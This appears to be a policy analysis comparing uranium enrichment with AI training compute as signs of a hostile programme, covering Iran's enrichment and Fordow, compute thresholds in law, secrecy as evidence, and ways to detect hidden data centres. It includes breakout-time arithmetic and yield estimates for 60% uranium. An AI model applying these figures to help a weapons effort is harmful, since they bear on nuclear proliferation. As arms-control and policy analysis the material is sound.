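V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

The separative work is the total value of what comes out minus the total value of what went in. With P, T and F for the kilograms of product, tails and feed:

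SWU = P × V(product) + T × V(tails) − F × V(feed)

Suppose a country wants 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, starting from natural uranium at 0.711% and leaving 0.3% in the tails. Uranium-235 is conserved, so the country needs (90 − 0.3)/(0.711 − 0.3), or about 218 kg, of feed and produces about 217 kg of tails. The formula gives values of 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. After multiplying each value by its mass, the work is 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 SWU.

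Most of this work happens at low concentrations, because the plant has to remove so much uranium-238 at the start. By the time the uranium reaches 5%, the original 218 kg has shrunk to 19 kg. The table shows what remains at each stage and how long a plant with a capacity of 10,000 SWU a year would take to finish 25 kg at 90%, roughly enough for one bomb.

| Starting material | Amount needed per kg at 90% | Share of the work already done | Work left for 25 kg | Time at 10,000 SWU a year |
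|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.711%) | 218 kg | 0% | 4,820 SWU | 176 days |
| 5% | 19 kg | 71% | 1,390 SWU | 51 days |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 90% | 460 SWU | 17 days |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 98% | 113 SWU | 4 days |

The last column is breakout time, the work left divided by the plant's capacity. These times are theoretical minimums, since operators also need time to rearrange the centrifuges and fill them with gas.

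The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), reports estimates that before the strikes of June 2025 Iran could perform 60,000 to 100,000 separative work units (SWU) of enrichment a year. At that rate, the 113 SWU needed to turn 60% uranium into one bomb's worth at 90% would in theory take less than a day. Wrecking the plants did not rule out a bomb, because the centrifuges had already done nearly all the enrichment work on the 60% stock. Holdren calculates that if Iran could reach a quarter of that stock and run 1% of its old centrifuges, it could have enough weapons-grade uranium for three bombs in four and a half months.

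Enrichment capacity alone is a poor warning sign. Fuelling one large power reactor takes about 146,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, and Holdren estimates that the same centrifuges could instead enrich enough uranium for roughly 15 to 30 bombs. Iran's plants were too small to fuel even its one power reactor, which runs on Russian fuel, but he still thinks Iran most likely had mixed motives, including fuelling future power stations and having a weapons option.

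The level of enrichment is much more informative. Some advanced reactor designs work best close to 20%, but there is little civilian demand for uranium enriched above that level. A few research reactors and some navies' submarines use highly enriched uranium, so a stock at 60% does not prove that a country wants a bomb. But a country without such reactors has few innocent reasons to make it. A bomb also may not need uranium enriched to 90%. Unclassified calculations that Holdren cites suggest that a simple implosion bomb could use 60% uranium without further enrichment and explode with a force of 2.5 to 4 kilotons, compared with 10 to 15 for the same mass of weapons-grade material.

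Enrichment is a good warning sign because the work required to enrich uranium never changes, and because most civilian uses need enrichment well below the level a bomb designer wants.

### The arithmetic of a training run

Training compute has an equally simple formula. It appears in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study that Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) wrote for the European Commission's research centre:

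Compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so a training run reaches 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The American company xAI already had a cluster of this size in July 2024.

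An outsider who knew the exact number of chips in a cluster could still badly misjudge how much training it can do. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation between 20% and 60%, so the same training run could take from 19 to 58 days. Lower-precision arithmetic also roughly doubles a chip's peak speed. Together, these two unknowns mean that a cluster could do about six times as much training in a month as an observer had assumed.

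Developers can also check the figure by multiplying six by the number of parameters in use and the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to adjust the model afterwards. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a much more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues want regulators to ask for both estimates and look for discrepancies. A foreign government would often have to rely on a rough chip count.

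Even so, compute has advantages as something to monitor. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that these factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and machines. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide in a small site.

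Electricity use is a better clue in AI than in the nuclear case. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. By Holdren's figures, modern centrifuges that could fuel a large reactor, or supply those 15 to 30 bombs a year, need only about 2 megawatts.

But FLOP correspond to separative work, and enrichment was such a good warning sign because of the percentage. An analyst who knew only how much separative work a country did each year could not tell whether it was making fuel or bombs. If anything, a larger total would suggest fuel, since a year's supply for one big reactor takes about thirty times as much work as the uranium for one bomb. To work as a warning sign, compute would need a measure like the percentage, with a level that a hostile programme reaches and a harmless one does not.

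### Looking for a level that only a weapon needs

Nobody has found an amount of training compute that indicates a weapons purpose the way high uranium enrichment can. Training Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times the 10^25 FLOP at which the European Union applies its strictest rules for AI models, and Meta published the weights for anyone to download. Customers want capable models for writing software and answering questions, so commercial developers have good reason to keep training bigger ones.

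Compute does not separate military models from civilian ones at the lower end either. Software that recognises vehicles in drone footage needs far less training than a chatbot, and armed forces that want a large model can buy a commercial one. According to The Cipher Brief, Anthropic was the first AI company to put frontier models on the American government's classified networks, and it signed a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. The two sides later fell out over the company's restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. An outsider could not have learned from a FLOP count what the military was allowed to do with the models.

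A rival would learn little about a country's intentions from seeing its AI programme cross a compute threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of hostile AI programmes and 80% of harmless frontier programmes pass 10^26 FLOP. A government that initially thought the two equally likely should raise its estimate of hostility from 50% to 53% when it sees a programme cross that threshold. Suppose also that 60% of countries that wanted a bomb, but only 3% of other countries with centrifuges, enriched uranium to 60% U-235. Seeing a country do so should raise the government's estimate that it wants a bomb from 50% to 95%.

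A much higher threshold, one that no business could currently justify reaching, would soon be out of date. Training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. At that pace, commercial developers would reach a threshold set at ten times the largest existing run in about a year and a half. An enormous cluster with no visible customers would be more suspicious than an even larger one that serves millions of people, but the warning sign would then be the lack of customers rather than the cluster's size.

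### Getting the same capability for less compute

The 193 SWU in the enrichment example follow from thermodynamics, so that figure will not change. The compute needed for a given AI capability, however, keeps falling as developers find better training methods. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, in two years it would take about 10^25 at the slow rate and about 3 × 10^22 at the fast one. The 100,000-chip cluster would need three days in the first case and twelve minutes in the second. The estimates probably differ partly because capability has no natural unit, so they depend heavily on which abilities a researcher measures. An analyst setting a warning threshold two years ahead would face an uncertainty of about 400-fold from this source alone.

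Restricting a rival's chips would not necessarily stop its algorithms from improving. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight caps on researchers' compute would dramatically slow algorithmic progress.

Leading developers, however, have mostly used efficiency gains to build better models instead of saving money, so the best models have still been among those that used the most compute. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models at any given time, and it seems quite good for that. A government could likewise use compute to judge which foreign developers are near the front, but it would still not know how close any of them was to something dangerous.

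Developers can also use distillation, training one model on another's outputs, to benefit from compute that someone else paid for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distillation and the reuse of existing models can produce comparable capabilities with substantially less compute. The reduction is hard to estimate because it depends on the models and the task, and because a company that has distilled a competitor's model without permission is unlikely to publish the details. American legislators have proposed a Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, aimed at Chinese distillation.

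Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A government that downloads an open-weight model may therefore start with 99% of the computing already done, like a country with a stock of 60% enriched uranium.

The resemblance is limited, though, because using 99% of the compute doesn't put a developer 99% of the way to any particular ability. The last stage can also take a lot of compute. According to an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for R1, its step-by-step reasoning model, on work after the main training. A bomb-maker with 60% enriched uranium knows what work remains and how much of it there is, while a developer adapting a model often has to find out by trying.

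A model can also become more capable after training by using more compute to answer, for example by reasoning through more steps or by making many attempts and keeping the best. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that using models took about four times as much compute as training them, and expects the share for use to grow. It argues that any measure of what a model can do should include run-time compute. The ratio is a single reported figure and will vary between companies, but if it is even roughly right, most of the activity in a country's data centres is not training.

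The same chips can train a model and run it. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the 100,000-chip cluster could in principle produce 50 million tokens a second from a model with 400 billion parameters. That assumes 40% utilisation, which is optimistic for generating tokens. A rival would be making a mistake if it relaxed when a training run ended, because only then would the owner begin to use the model on a large scale.

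This objection is stronger against counting the compute in training runs than against counting chips. Barnett suggests that if dangerous performance requires a lot of run-time compute, it may be feasible only on large clusters that governments would want to monitor anyway. But ordinary use needs much less compute, and a few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands to train.

Open-weight models make the problem worse because they let a country acquire advanced AI without a large training run that rivals could notice. The Cipher Brief reports assessments that Chinese open models trail the best American proprietary ones by about three to six months, while broader estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation, are closer to seven. On those figures, a capability that an American company releases in January could be available for download by August.

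The lag is not a precise measurement, because it compares only published models, and American and Chinese companies may both have better ones that they have not released. Carlos Perez, a security specialist quoted by The Cipher Brief, says the real gap could be smaller or larger than it looks because China also runs models that outsiders cannot examine. The lag is also a poor measure of military strength, since armed forces take years to absorb a new technology. Still, even a one-year lag would be a problem for a rival trying to use training compute as a warning sign.

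### What the legal thresholds are for

Several governments have nevertheless written compute thresholds into law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft and hacking. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to recall models and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, 2025).

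California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), developers must publish a transparency report and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 figure and takes effect in January 2027. Federal safeguards remain largely voluntary, as Tam explains in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (2026).

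These thresholds serve as filters because regulators cannot examine every model. A developer can estimate how much compute a model will use before training begins, when there is nothing to test. The filter can be quite crude because regulators can examine the models more closely later. In the EU, a provider can argue that a model above the threshold does not belong in the strict category, and the Commission can place a model below the threshold in that category.

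Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 because the present one catches too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also think the right number depends partly on how many models the regulator has the staff to assess. That is sensible for a regulator, but a state would need an alarm line based on the danger a rival poses, and the regulator's staffing does not affect how dangerous China is to the United States.

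The laws also leave out much of what would worry a rival. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The existing thresholds all apply to individual models, so they don't measure a country's total stock of chips. None of them includes compute used at run time, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate models in use.

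Even for training, lawyers and engineers have trouble agreeing on what to count. If a developer generates 100 examples with another model and trains on the best ten, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100, unless the resulting data are publicly accessible. Erben and colleagues would generally exclude this compute because synthetic data pass easily between developers and are difficult to trace, though they acknowledge that the AI Act lists synthetic data among the things to include. An intelligence agency would find it much harder to make the same calculation for a foreign laboratory, because it could not ask for the company's records as a regulator can.

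The United States already includes thresholds for training compute in its outbound investment rules, which restrict the money that Americans can put into Chinese technology companies. This shows that a government will act on a compute figure, at least to restrict investment, but it is weak evidence that the figure separates hostile programmes from harmless ones.

A compute threshold could become more informative if states agreed not to cross it. Uranium enriched to 4% is no use in a bomb, but the 2015 nuclear deal capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67%, so if Iran had made any 4% uranium under the deal, the other parties would have learned that it was willing to break it. Barnett discusses an international agreement that would prohibit training above a set amount of compute and put large clusters under monitoring. A state that trained a model above that limit would be breaking the agreement, whatever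 the model was for.

Governments would have to keep lowering such a line as algorithms improved, and Barnett thinks they would also have to restrict some research if they wanted it to hold for more than a few months. Iran's negotiators did not have to worry that a new paper would halve the number of centrifuges needed for a bomb.

### Measuring capability instead

If compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, governments could test the model. AI companies already use capability thresholds. OpenAI's safety framework has two for cybersecurity. A model counts as High if it could remove obstacles to large-scale attacks, such as by automating operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading developers'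 models on hacking exercises and simulated attacks on computer networks, often before release.

These levels are much closer to what a rival fears. A model that can break into a power grid's control system is dangerous whether training it took 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP, and a direct test would pick up gains from better algorithms, distillation and longer run time. But the tests go out of date quickly. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) that AI's cybersecurity capabilities are doubling every five months, which would mean more than fivefold growth in a year.

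Fist and colleagues favour another capability threshold, based on how far AI has automated AI research. They want the American government to determine when this automation would pose severe risks, and then to encourage companies that pass that point to shift resources towards safety work or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Such a threshold might give earlier warning of sudden progress than a hacking test would. But their first set of recommendations would give the government and the public more visibility into automated research, which suggests that even the American government does not see enough of what happens inside American companies, and the Chinese government presumably sees less.

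How much a rival can observe depends mainly on whether the developer has released the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it thoroughly. With a commercial model, a foreign intelligence service may be able to open an account and try it, a kind of access nuclear analysts never had to a centrifuge plant. Tests through an account can understate the model's abilities, since the public version may refuse tasks that the developer's staff or government can get the model to perform.

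Access may also be shrinking. Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* (2026) describes a reported US Commerce Department order for Anthropic to cut off non-Americans from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models at the time. The department later lifted the controls on Fable 5, which has more safeguards, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved partners. China's commerce ministry has talked with technology companies about banning exports of China's best models, and Chinese legal scholars have considered a law that could keep frontier systems inside the country or withhold them from the public. Both governments may have good reasons for such restrictions, but the restrictions would make it harder for each government to find out what AI systems the other has.

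To learn what a secret model can do, a rival would have to rely on spies or on what the developer says. A company's announcement that its model has reached an alarming level could be an honest warning, good advertising, or both. Business Standard makes this point about Mythos, whose reputation has benefited from how little outsiders know about it. A government might instead have reason to play down what its laboratories have achieved.

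Better measurement would still not settle a country's intent. Defenders and attackers need the same skill at finding flaws, so a harmless programme that produces excellent programmers will tend to produce excellent hackers too. A high score on a hacking test would give a rival reason to improve its defences, but little reason to think the other country was planning an attack.

A government's best evidence about a rival's unreleased models may come from testing models built in its own country. If a British or American laboratory finds that a new model can take over a simulated power grid, officials can reasonably guess that other leading developers will soon have models that can do the same. The published lag of three to seven months gives officials a rough idea of how soon, provided that the models they cannot see are not much better than the ones they can.

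## Does an undisclosed training run signal what a hidden nuclear site signals?

When a country keeps a model or a data centre secret, its rivals have to decide whether the secrecy itself is a bad sign. Countries have usually treated a rival's secrecy about nuclear plants as a bad sign.

*Atomic Ambiguity* (Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark, 2022) tested how nuclear latency affects American offers of cooperation, using data on individual dealings between governments, such as visits, offers and threats. Countries that openly ran laboratory-scale enrichment or reprocessing facilities tended to receive more cooperative overtures from the United States. Countries that made a concerted effort to hide such facilities, at laboratory scale or the larger pilot scale, tended to receive fewer.

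This is a correlation, and countries that hide nuclear plants are often already on bad terms with Washington, which could explain both the hiding and the lack of overtures. The United States also cannot have reacted to a plant before it knew or suspected that the plant existed, so other differences between these countries may explain some of the gap. Overtures to countries with open programmes don't prove that Washington was relaxed about those programmes either. Mattiacci and colleagues suggest that such overtures may help to counter proliferation, so the United States may have made them to countries that worried it.

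### Fordow and the duty to declare

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA by letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the American, French and British leaders announced that Iran had been building it secretly for several years (White House, *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility*, 2009). Inspectors who visited the site, Fordow, in late October found construction at an advanced stage. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges but did not yet contain any.

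Iran admitted that it was building the plant, so the dispute was over when it should have disclosed it. In 2003 it had accepted the revised Code 3.1, which requires a country to send the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. Iran stopped applying this rule in March 2007 and went back to an older version, under which the information is normally due 180 days before nuclear material arrives. Fordow was not scheduled to open until 2011, so Iran's letter would have met the older version's deadline.

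The IAEA held that the revised rule still applied. Iran said it had started the plant in the second half of 2007. Even by that account, it reported the plant about two years late. Commercial satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006.

The duty to declare made Iran's silence informative. A country with an innocent plant can comply by sending drawings to the IAEA, and most do. American officials therefore treated the silence as evidence about Iran's aims. Their talking points, in Iran Watch's *Public Points for Qom Disclosure* (2009), describe a familiar pattern of concealment that "casts serious doubts on its claims of peaceful intent". The IAEA concluded more narrowly that the late declaration made it less confident that Iran had no other hidden plants.

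Iran told the IAEA that its main enrichment plant at Natanz was under threat of military attack, and that it had built Fordow so that enrichment could continue if Natanz were bombed. The fear was reasonable, since the United States did bomb both plants in June 2025. But a government that wanted a weapon would have had the same fear, so the explanation does little to show whether Iran wanted one.

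Fordow looked suspicious for reasons other than its secrecy. Ploughshares' *Obama* reports that American officials thought its 3,000 centrifuges could make about one bomb's worth of material a year. That number of centrifuges is far too small to fuel a power reactor. President Obama said the plant's size and configuration were inconsistent with a peaceful programme. Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* reported that the plant was on a military base. Natanz had also been secret until 2002. Fordow is therefore good evidence that concealment can alarm rivals, but it cannot show how much alarm concealment alone would have caused.

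After the hidden plant was exposed, President Sarkozy threatened sanctions unless Iran changed course by December. The IAEA's board rebuked Iran in November, and the Security Council imposed new sanctions the following June. Iran's envoy responded to the IAEA's rebuke by saying that his country would stop any cooperation beyond its obligations, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*. The exposure therefore made it harder to look for other hidden plants.

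### Nobody has to declare a training run

AI has no equivalent of Code 3.1, the nuclear safeguards provision on when states must declare new facilities. No treaty obliges a government to tell a rival about a training run, whether the developer is a company or an army. The European and American laws that use compute thresholds require companies to report to regulators, so a government in Beijing learns little from them.

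Most frontier training runs are undisclosed while they are underway, because companies usually announce a model only when it is ready for customers. A government that searched a rival's territory for undisclosed runs would find many, and nearly all of them would be ordinary product development.

Companies have good commercial reasons not to disclose training runs. Details of a model's size, data and training methods would help competitors copy it, and an early announcement might stop customers from buying the current version. Outsiders often cannot work out the missing figures. Epoch AI, quoted in a post on Poliverso, says that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much they use it. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangements for a particular site are sometimes secret, so outsiders may not know about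 a training run even when they can see the data centre where it takes place.

Companies may also stay quiet about a model because they think it is dangerous or easy to steal. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which is restricted to approved partners, is a mild example. Foreign governments know the model exists but cannot freely test it. The restriction can be a sign of caution, because a reckless developer might have sold the model to everyone, but Chinese officials could equally suspect that the United States was keeping its best hacking tool for itself.

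Experts are advising the United States to become more secretive. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a plan for purpose-built sites, which it recommends for national security and emergency response. The sites would protect models from the most capable foreign spies, partly with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* opens with Los Alamos, the secret town where Americans built the atomic bomb, and argues that protecting a model's weights from foreign adversaries would take unprecedented security. A country that took this advice only to prevent theft would end up with what looked very much like a weapons project.

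Fear of attack is another motive for secrecy, as it was at Fordow. Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centres in March 2026, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). After that, an owner might well want to bury the next site or keep its location secret. Hendrycks and colleagues want both transparent data centres and a believable threat of sabotage, but the threat gives every owner, hostile or harmless, a reason to hide.

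### How much suspicion secrecy should add

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a government should change its mind when it discovers that a programme is secret:

P(hostile | secret) = P(secret | hostile) × P(hostile) / P(secret)

The denominator, P(secret), is the chance that a programme is secret, whether it is hostile or harmless. The figures below are invented, and they are whole numbers to make the rule easier to follow.

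If 100 of 1,000 nuclear programmes are hostile, a rival starts with a 10% suspicion that any given one is hostile. Suppose 80% of the hostile programmes hide a facility, but only 5% of the harmless ones do, because they have a duty to declare their facilities. Then 80 hostile programmes and 45 harmless ones have a hidden facility. A rival that discovers a hidden facility should raise its suspicion from 10% to 64% (80 out of 125).

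Suppose there are 1,000 AI programmes, again with 100 hostile ones, and that 90% of the hostile programmes and 70% of the harmless ones keep training runs secret. Then 90 hostile programmes and 630 harmless ones have secret runs. A rival that discovers a secret run should raise its estimate of the chance that the programme is hostile only from 10% to 12.5% (90 out of 720).

Secrecy is much weaker evidence of hostility in the AI example than in the nuclear one, even though hostile programmes are more secretive in the AI example, because so many harmless AI programmes are secretive too. The duty to declare makes secrecy stronger evidence in the nuclear example because fewer harmless programmes hide anything. Without that duty, if half of the harmless nuclear programmes hid something, a hidden facility would raise the probability that a programme is hostile to only about 15%.

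The 90% figure may be too high. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe three strategies for a country that wants the bomb. It can hedge by building up its abilities under the legal cover of a civilian programme, hide a weapons effort and hope to reveal a finished arsenal, or sprint openly. They expect countries to hedge when detection is likely and to hide when it is not. In AI, hedging would be attractive even if detection were unlikely, because the civilian programme is legal, useful and pays for itself. If only 70% of hostile AI programmes were secretive, the same share as harmless ones, discovering a secret run should not change a rival's estimate of whether the programme is hostile.

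A lack of evidence for a covert AI programme is not a sign of successful concealment. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, a speculative essay about a large Chinese military complex, admits that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a government with a covert programme would try to conceal the evidence. That is true, but a site with no AI programme would show no evidence either. Since a real programme would sometimes leave traces, finding none after a proper search should make a covert programme seem slightly less likely.

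### Which kinds of secrecy would be more telling?

Some kinds of secrecy are rarer among harmless programmes, and military control of a site may be one of them. It added to the suspicion about Fordow because a civilian fuel plant has little need to be on a military base. Armed forces have many ordinary uses for computing, though, so a secure centre for running purchased models would not be surprising. A military site large enough to train a frontier model would be more unusual, since an army can usually get such a model from a company for much less. Even then, a rival could conclude that the army wanted its own model, but not that it planned to dominate anyone.

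A disguised chip purchase is more suspicious from some buyers than from others. Secret procurement has been a valuable clue in nuclear cases, and Allison and Herzog mention foreign purchasing in Iraq's clandestine programme and the illicit supply network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. But the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so a Chinese company that only wants to build a shopping assistant may use a front company to buy them. An American government agency that bought 50,000 chips through shell companies would be much more suspicious, because it could have ordered them openly.

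The third candidate, researchers who suddenly stop publishing, has a famous precedent. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then serving in the air force, searched foreign journals in a university library at Voronezh for responses to the result. He found none. The journals had recently been full of work on nuclear fission, but now they contained almost nothing on it, and the leading American nuclear physicists had almost stopped publishing. Flyorov concluded that the Americans had made the work secret because they were trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet project.

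He was right. American physicists had begun withholding papers on fission in 1940 to keep them from Germany, and the absence of those papers revealed the work to him. The inference was strong because scientists normally compete to publish first. Many physicists had moved to radar and other military work during the war, but that explained a general decline in physics papers better than the near-disappearance of one exciting subject.

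Flyorov's letter probably mattered less to Soviet policy than the story suggests, because Soviet spies had already obtained British plans for a bomb in 1941. The silence also did not show whether the Americans, then Soviet allies, were a danger to the Soviet Union.

A modern Flyorov would learn little from continued silence at the big American AI companies, which already publish little about how they build their best models. University groups and the developers of open-weight models would be more revealing, because they usually publish their methods and a sudden stop would be noticeable. Suppose thirty specialists in one subject, at several Chinese universities, stopped publishing within the same few months and did not turn up at any known company. Ordinary commercial caution would not easily explain that, but a new secrecy law, such as the one Chinese legal scholars have considered, could.

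To continue the invented example, suppose that such a silence is four times as likely if the programme is hostile as if it is harmless. A rival that put the chance of a hostile programme at 12.5% after finding a secret training run should now raise it to about 36%. This would be a serious warning, though the programme would still more likely be harmless.

A rival should not multiply in every further sign this way, because one decision can produce several of them. If a government takes over a laboratory, the military may guard the site, the laboratory may make its purchases discreetly and its researchers may stop publishing. An analyst who counted these as three independent pieces of evidence would become far too confident, especially if the government had acted mainly to stop foreign spies from stealing the model.

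### Could a rival find a hidden data centre?

Katzke and Futerman think a state project to build superintelligence would probably be too large to keep secret. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives more detailed estimates based on a site's computing power, measured as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply it.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | What is visible from outside | Chance of finding it |
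|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling equipment | Good, and hiding it would be difficult |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, odd on such a small building | Mostly good, unless the owner hides it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with nothing distinctive about it | Very poor |

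Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out an actively hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 10,000 could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month, at the utilisation assumed earlier.

The estimate for satellites comes from only one piece of open research, in which a program that classified images of buildings caught every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But an agency would also face owners trying to hide their sites, for example underground or inside a factory with its own cooling towers.

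Electricity records could help reveal an undisclosed data centre, since it draws a large, steady load. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too, and the United States has at least 137 such mines. To get the records, a foreign government would also need the local utility's cooperation or a way into its computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s, including the servers around them, at about 130 MW, and the output of the reactors on some aircraft carriers at up to the low hundreds of megawatts. A determined state might therefore run a large site without using the grid.

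Supply chains can also help reveal hidden sites, because few companies make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. That limit is high, at ten times the size of the largest site in the table, but the missing chips are much more likely to be scattered among many small owners than gathered at one site. Data centres also need other specialised components, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' records of these to look for hidden sites.

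Knowing who owns an AI chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified facilities that house only about 15% of the world's AI chips. It looked only for large sites that public sources could confirm, so the figure doesn't measure what a spy agency could find, but it does show that an uncatalogued data centre is normal. Developers can also spread training over many smaller clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that this is becoming more successful and would make physical detection harder.

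A state that wanted to hide a training run would probably not need to hide a building, because it could use part of a known commercial data centre. Satellites can find the cooling towers and utility records can show that the chips are busy, but neither can show whether the chips are training a customer-service model or one that breaks into power grids. At a declared enrichment plant, inspectors can at least take samples and measure the uranium.

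For now, the best source on a training run's purpose is likely to be someone who works on it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that whistleblower programmes will remain useful even if developers split their training among small clusters, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, leaks and interviews as highly feasible within a year. Fordow partly supports this. Several governments gave the IAEA extensive information about the plant's design, more than satellite pictures could have supplied, and it matched what the inspectors found. But informants can be wrong or dishonest. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball made up a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States used it in 2003 to argue for war.

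## What can a rival learn from leaders' talk of AI supremacy?

Governments that cannot see inside a rival's data centres can still listen to its leaders, who talk about AI constantly. A few words about nuclear weapons have sometimes caused alarm. In 1974 the Shah of Iran said his country would have nuclear weapons "without any doubt, and sooner than one might think", and other governments began to worry about what his reactors were for.

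A promise to use nuclear technology only for electricity gets less attention, because a country that wanted a bomb would say the same thing. The Shah's remark was more believable because a leader who announces plans for a bomb invites sanctions or an attack. Most leaders who want one therefore keep quiet.

### Former rebels with enrichment plants

In the conference paper *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, Fuhrmann (2015) asked whether costly signals change how other countries treat a latent state, or whether those countries judge its leader instead. He argued that people who join rebellions tend to be aggressive, defiant of rules and willing to take risks, which is also how officials picture someone who would build a bomb. When a former rebel leading a country acquires an enrichment plant, officials may therefore assume that the leader wants a bomb, using the same mental shortcut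 as people who guess that a man who loves numbers is an accountant.

Private beliefs are hard to study across dozens of countries, so Fuhrmann looked at behaviour. His data run from 1945 to 2000, and each observation pairs a latent state with a neighbour or a major power in a single year. He recorded whether the other country started a militarised dispute, which could be anything from a threat to a war. He also recorded three signals that ought to be costly:

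- whether the latent state's leaders had publicly said in the previous five years that they would build a bomb, as 13 countries did at some point
- whether it had ratified the NPT, which opens its plants to inspectors
- how much nuclear electricity it produced, since a country with many reactors has a genuine use for a fuel plant

In a simple comparison, all three signals seem to work. Other countries were about twice as likely to start a dispute with a latent state after it promised a bomb, and about 40% less likely if it had joined the NPT. They were three times as likely if a former rebel led it. But when Fuhrmann controlled for distance, military power, democracy, past disputes and several other differences, none of the three signals had a statistically significant effect. Having a former rebel as leader still did, raising the probability of a dispute by 67%.

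Fuhrmann's figures don't quite establish his conclusion that countries seem to judge intentions more by who the leader is than by how the leader behaves. The coefficient and standard error he reports for a promise to build a bomb give a 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of a dispute that runs from a fall of about 20% to more than a doubling. For a leader's past as a rebel, the interval runs from a rise of about 10% to a rise of about 170%. These ranges overlap so much that a leader's words could matter as much as a leader's past.

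The effect of rebel leadership also loses statistical significance among pairs of countries that were already rivals, which are the pairs most like the United States and China. Fuhrmann suggests that rivals may ignore such details about each other. He also acknowledges that former rebels are more aggressive on average than other leaders, so a country that fears them is not necessarily mistaken.

None of this is of much direct use to an AI analyst, because neither Trump nor Xi is a former insurgent. A rival could look at other parts of a leader's record, but the only other experience Fuhrmann tested was military service, which made no significant difference.

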